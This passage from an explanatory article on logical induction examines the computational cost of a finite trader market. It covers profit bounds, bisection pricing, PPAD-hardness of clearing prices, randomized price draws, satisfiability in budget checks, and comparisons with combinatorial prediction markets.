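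The limits that grow with √T do extend to sums of traders. If the Prod rule keeps the profit of each of two traders below 2√(T ln N), their combined profit is below 4√(T ln N), or $858 with 100 traders and 10,000 days. In the example, A and B order up to two shares a day, which doubles the limit. With five traders in the market, A and B could together make at most $1,015 over 10,000 days. At a constant price of 50 cents they would make $5,000, so with same-day settlement, a market that combines budgets with the Prod rule cannot keep the price at 50 cents. Their average combined profit per day can't stay above any fixed positive amount forever, although the total may still grow without limit.

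## How much cheaper is the finite market to compute?

Each day the market has to run the traders' programs, find prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing, and, while bets are open, find for each trader the plausible world in which that trader is worst off. A fixed list of N traders limits only the first of these tasks.

### Running the traders

The original algorithm adds a trader every day, and later traders may take much longer to run. It also runs a copy of each trader for every budget that could limit its orders. If no trader orders more than one share a day, 1,000 traders with 1,000 budgets each give about a million budgeted orders on day 1,000. A market with 100 traders and budgets of $1, $2, $4 and so on has 1,100 budgeted orders that day, counting each trader's copies with budgets above $1,000 as one.

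Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time of their algorithm "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries rational prices. If the list of traders is fixed, the running time no longer depends on how the algorithm orders them.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can take any provable sentence and any margin and calculate a day after which a logical inductor's price for the sentence stays within that margin of $1. With such a program, one could decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the price is ever outside the margin after the calculated day. The search finds a proof if there is one, and otherwise the check eventually finds the price outside some margin, because the price of an unprovable sentence converges to a limit below $1. But no program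 can decide provability in general. The same argument applies to a finite market whose bundles secure coherent limits and non-dogmatism, so no program can calculate such days for that market either.

### One sentence a day

For a single sentence, bisection finds the price quickly. Let D(p) be the combined order at price p.

1. Check whether 0 or 1 is a clearing price, and if so, use it.
2. Otherwise, start with the interval from a = 0 to b = 1, where D(a) is positive and D(b) is negative.
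3. Compute D at the midpoint m. If it is zero, stop. If it is positive, replace a by m, and if it is negative, replace b by m.
4. Repeat step 3 until the interval is no longer than ε.

Take the earlier combined order of 0.45 − 0.75p, which clears at 60 cents.

| Round | Midpoint | Combined order | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.113 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | −0.019 | 0.5 to 0.625 |
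| 4 | 0.5625 | 0.028 | 0.5625 to 0.625 |

Bisecting to a precision of ε takes log₂(1/ε) rounds, rounded up, and each round evaluates N orders. A precision of 0.001 takes ten rounds. With 100 traders and a check at each end of the price range, that is 1,200 evaluations a day, or 12 million over 10,000 days. Trying every price at intervals of 0.001 would take about 100,000 evaluations a day.

Even a small price error can leave a large order unmatched if demand changes quickly with price. If the combined order changes by at most L shares per dollar, a price error of ε dollars leaves at most Lε shares unmatched. The earlier trader that switches from buying one share at 49 cents to selling one at 51 cents changes its order by 100 shares per dollar between those prices. An error of a tenth of a cent can then leave a tenth of a share unmatched, and the market may lose about 5 cents on it.

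Budgets can make demand steeper. Suppose a trader has 0.1 cents left and wants one share at any price. It can afford the whole share at 0.1 cents but only half at 0.2 cents, so just above 0.1 cents its order falls at a rate of 1,000 shares per dollar.

The market needs about log₂(L/g) rounds to keep the combined trader's possible gain below g, so doubling the slope L adds only one round. The market doesn't need the value of L, since it can check the possible gain after every round and stop once it is below g.

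The original allowance of 2⁻ᵗ dollars on day t is stricter than necessary here. With L = 100, it requires 10,007 rounds on day 10,000 and prices with thousands of digits. An allowance of 1/(t(t + 1)) dollars requires only 34 rounds on that day, and it gives the same profit cap of 2N − 1 because it also adds up to no more than a dollar over all days.

### Several sentences at once

Bisection works because the sign of the order shows which half of the interval to keep. With several sentences, the order for one may depend on the prices of the others, and then its sign no longer shows which half to keep.

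Suppose φ costs p, ψ costs q, and the only trader orders q − 0.5 shares of φ and 0.5 − p shares of ψ. The market clears only when both prices are 50 cents. An obvious way to search is to raise the price of whatever the trader buys and lower the price of whatever it sells. Starting from 70 cents for φ and 50 for ψ, this lowers the price of ψ, then lowers the price of φ, then raises the price of ψ, then raises the price of φ. The prices circle the solution without reaching it, and if each adjustment is a fixed multiple of the order, they slowly spiral outwards.

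The proof that clearing prices exist can't avoid Brouwer's theorem, because their existence implies the theorem. Let g be any continuous map from the cube of possible prices to itself, and let a trader order g(p) − p shares at the price list p. At clearing prices, the trader can buy a sentence only at $1 and sell one only at $0. But the entries of g(p) all lie between 0 and 1, so it can't buy at $1 or sell at $0. It therefore orders nothing, and g(p) = p. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, note this equivalence between Brouwer's theorem and the existence of clearing prices for a general form of the clearing condition.

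The original MarketMaker finds prices for k sentences by brute force, checking all 2ᵏ combinations of truth values for every candidate list of prices. Since it also counts contradictory combinations, it could instead pick the worst truth value for each sentence separately, which takes k comparisons per list.

The number of candidates is the greater problem. On day 10 the allowance is about a tenth of a cent. If orders change about as fast as prices, a fine enough grid has roughly 1,000 prices per sentence, so five sentences give 10¹⁵ candidates. A computer that checks a billion candidates a second may need 12 days, or 32 years with a sixth sentence.

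### How hard is the search?

Clearing prices solve a variational inequality. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Variational Inequalities*, point out that such problems are PPAD-hard even if the function is linear and the solution is allowed a fixed error. This means they are at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, a class that includes finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, which is a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium always exists, but nobody knows how to find one in polynomial time, and most researchers doubt that such a method exists.

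A game in which each player has two moves can be written as a market. Each player is assigned a sentence, whose price is the probability that the player makes the first move. The order for that sentence is the first move's payoff minus the second's. At clearing prices, no player can gain by changing strategy. The trader that makes prices circle corresponds to matching pennies, in which one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. In the games used to prove the hardness result, the orders are linear and a single trader can place them all, so pricing many sentences together can be hard even for N = 1.

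If the market can only query the traders' orders at given prices, without inspecting their programs, the number of queries it needs can grow exponentially with the number of sentences. Unlike the PPAD result, this doesn't rest on an unproved assumption.

Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, found a similar obstacle for forecasts that must pass fuzzy calibration tests. In their proof, a forecaster predicts the moves in a two-player game, and each player responds almost optimally to the forecast of the other's move. If the forecasts are calibrated, they must be close to the players' responses, which are then close to a Nash equilibrium. An algorithm that reached good calibration in total time polynomial in the number of outcomes and in 1/ε would therefore solve every PPAD problem in randomised polynomial time. The proof concerns one event with many possible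 outcomes rather than many yes-or-no sentences, so it doesn't apply to bisection for one sentence a day.

### Lists of traders that are easy to price

These results describe the worst case, which many useful lists avoid. If the orders for each sentence depend only on its own price and on prices the market has already set that day, k bisections in a row are enough. This covers a trader that uses today's price of φ to bet on a sentence about that price.

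Forecasters that order their forecast minus the price are also easy to combine with traders that correct linear relations. In the earlier example with φ and "not φ", two forecasters and a correcting trader produced prices of 55 and 40 cents. These prices minimise

(0.6 − p)² + (0.3 − p)² + (0.2 − q)² + (0.4 − q)² + 4(1 − p − q)².

Each trader adds squared terms to a sum, which measure how far the prices are from its target prices. The sum is convex, so standard methods find its minimum in polynomial time, even for thousands of sentences. Weighting the traders by wealth, as the Prod rule does, keeps the sum convex. Budgeter may not, because how much it cuts an order depends on today's prices.

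*A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025) covers a wider class. In market terms, the Minty condition requires a price list p* such that, if every share were worth its price in p*, the combined order would not lose money at any prices. The orders at any other price list then show which side of that list p* is on, so the market can repeatedly discard part of the cube, much as bisection discards half an interval. The running time is polynomial in the number of sentences and the number of digits of precision. The trader that makes prices circle meets the condition, because it would break even at any prices if both shares were worth 50 cents.

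### Drawing the prices at random

For other lists, the market can draw a price list at random, which works even if the orders are not continuous. The probabilities come from a zero-sum game in which the market picks a price list from a grid, an opponent picks the truth values, and the opponent wins whatever the combined trader gains. If the market knew how often the opponent made each sentence true, it could choose the grid prices nearest to those frequencies, and the trader would gain very little on average. By the minimax theorem, some random mixture of price lists does equally well against every opponent. Linear programming finds this mixture, and Foster and Hart show that it needs at most k + 3 price lists.

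With many sentences, the grid becomes too large. Zhang and colleagues avoid the grid with an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of sentences and digits, although they describe the method behind it as slow in practice. They also give a simpler approach based on online learning. Applied to the market, it repeatedly adjusts the prices in the direction of the orders, then picks at random one of the price lists produced along the way. In the circling example, no single adjustment reaches the solution, but the price lists on the circle balance each other.

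The standard regret bound for such adjustments gives an idea of the cost. Start every price at 50 cents, and suppose the squares of the combined orders for all k sentences never add up to more than 1. After M adjustments of a suitable size, the combined trader's expected gain is at most

√k / (2√M).

For 100 sentences, 250,000 adjustments bring this down to one cent. Bringing it down to a tenth of a cent takes a hundred times as many adjustments. Each adjustment requires only one order from every trader.

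The traders submit their orders as before and trade at whatever prices the market draws. As a group, they may make money on a single day. If the market draws 70 cents for φ and 50 for ψ, the trader in the example sells a fifth of a share of ψ and makes 10 cents if ψ is false. Budgets still limit losses on every draw, but the profit cap now holds only on average. With 100 traders, budgets of $1 and same-day settlement, a trader's expected wealth is at most $200, so on any given day it has at most a 10% chance of owning $2,000 or more.

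Random prices may be inconvenient to use, since the possible draws can be far apart. Foster and Hart can confine the draws to neighbouring grid points, but their proof then needs a fixed point again. Publishing the average of the possible prices works in the circling example, where the average is 50 cents for both sentences, but not for every list.

The truth values also must not depend on the drawn prices. Zhang and colleagues show that if the truth values can depend on those prices in any way, finding a suitable mixture is as hard as finding a single clearing price list, but that a polynomial-time method still exists if the dependence is linear.

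### The worst plausible world

When bets stay open, Budgeter must compute the most each trader could lose in any plausible world. If the sentences are unrelated, it can find a trader's worst world one sentence at a time. A sentence is false in that world if the trader owns shares of it, and true if the trader has sold shares of it. For 50 sentences, this takes 50 comparisons instead of a search through about 10¹⁵ worlds. Budgeter can then use bisection to find how far to cut a new order, computing the worst world for each fraction it tries.

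Logical relations between the sentences make the problem much harder. Suppose a trader sells one share of a long sentence built from 50 shorter ones with "and", "or" and "not". The trader can lose money on the sale if and only if some plausible world makes the long sentence true. So even with one trader and one trade, Budgeter has to decide whether the long sentence can be true. This is the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in all cases, although existing programs solve many large instances.

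The original Budgeter goes through all the worlds and writes the result into the trader's order as a formula in the prices, with a separate part for each world. With ten unrelated sentences, the formula has 1,024 parts, and each additional one doubles that number.

A Budgeter would need less computation if it ignored all logical relations and treated every combination of truth values as plausible. It would sometimes overestimate a trader's possible loss but never underestimate it, so the profit caps would still hold. But it would stop traders whose profit depends on logical relations. For example, the earlier trader with a budget of $6 and ten shares each of φ and ψ has at least $11 once "φ or ψ" is proved, but this Budgeter would still allow it only $1.

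As a compromise, the market could let traders justify their own orders. This trader could cite the proof of "φ or ψ" to show that one share of each sentence is together worth at least a dollar. The market can check such an argument quickly, even if finding it would have taken a long time. A trader without a short argument may still run out of budget too early, in which case the market isn't guaranteed to be safe from that trader's original strategy.

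### Combinatorial prediction markets

Combinatorial prediction markets, which let people bet on combinations of events, face a similar problem. One well-known design, Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, gives every possible world a weight. The price of a sentence is the share of the total weight on worlds where it is true. When someone buys shares of a sentence, the weights of those worlds grow by a constant factor. This is a multiplicative weights algorithm with worlds as its experts.

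With three basic events and no trades so far, all eight worlds have equal weight. "A or B" is true in six of them, so it costs 75 cents. With 50 basic events there are about 10¹⁵ worlds, and computing a sentence's opening price means counting the worlds where it is true. The price is above zero exactly when the sentence can be true, so computing the price is at least as hard as deciding whether the sentence can be true. It can be harder. If a sentence consists of clauses of the form "A or B", joined by "and", a computer can quickly decide whether it can be true, but there is no known fast way to count the worlds where it is true.

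This computation ensures that the scoring rule's prices always form a probability distribution over the worlds. The finite market doesn't guarantee this, so it never requires counting worlds, but its prices satisfy only the relations that its traders enforce. Designers of combinatorial markets can make a similar tradeoff by pricing small groups of sentences separately and correcting only the inconsistencies they can find with little computation.

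### Implementations

Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* is a small package that implements the original algorithm, with "simplicity over efficiency" as its stated priority. For each update, the user supplies one newly observed sentence and one new trader. The package therefore doesn't list all efficiently computable traders itself, and any actual run has only finitely many.

The documented example performs two updates. After the first, "the sky is blue" is priced at $1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" at $0, although the first sentence implies the second. After the second update, the two prices are swapped, and a third sentence is priced at $0. The logical induction criterion permits these prices because it allows any errors on finitely many days, but they show how little two updates can improve a market's prices.

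The documentation gives no running times and no results for larger problems. There appear to be no published measurements of how a full logical inductor or a finite market with budgets performs as the number of sentences grows. The earlier simulation with 100 Kelly bettors is larger, but the bettors traded on a single event and the price was a weighted average, so the simulation didn't need to search for prices or check plausible worlds.
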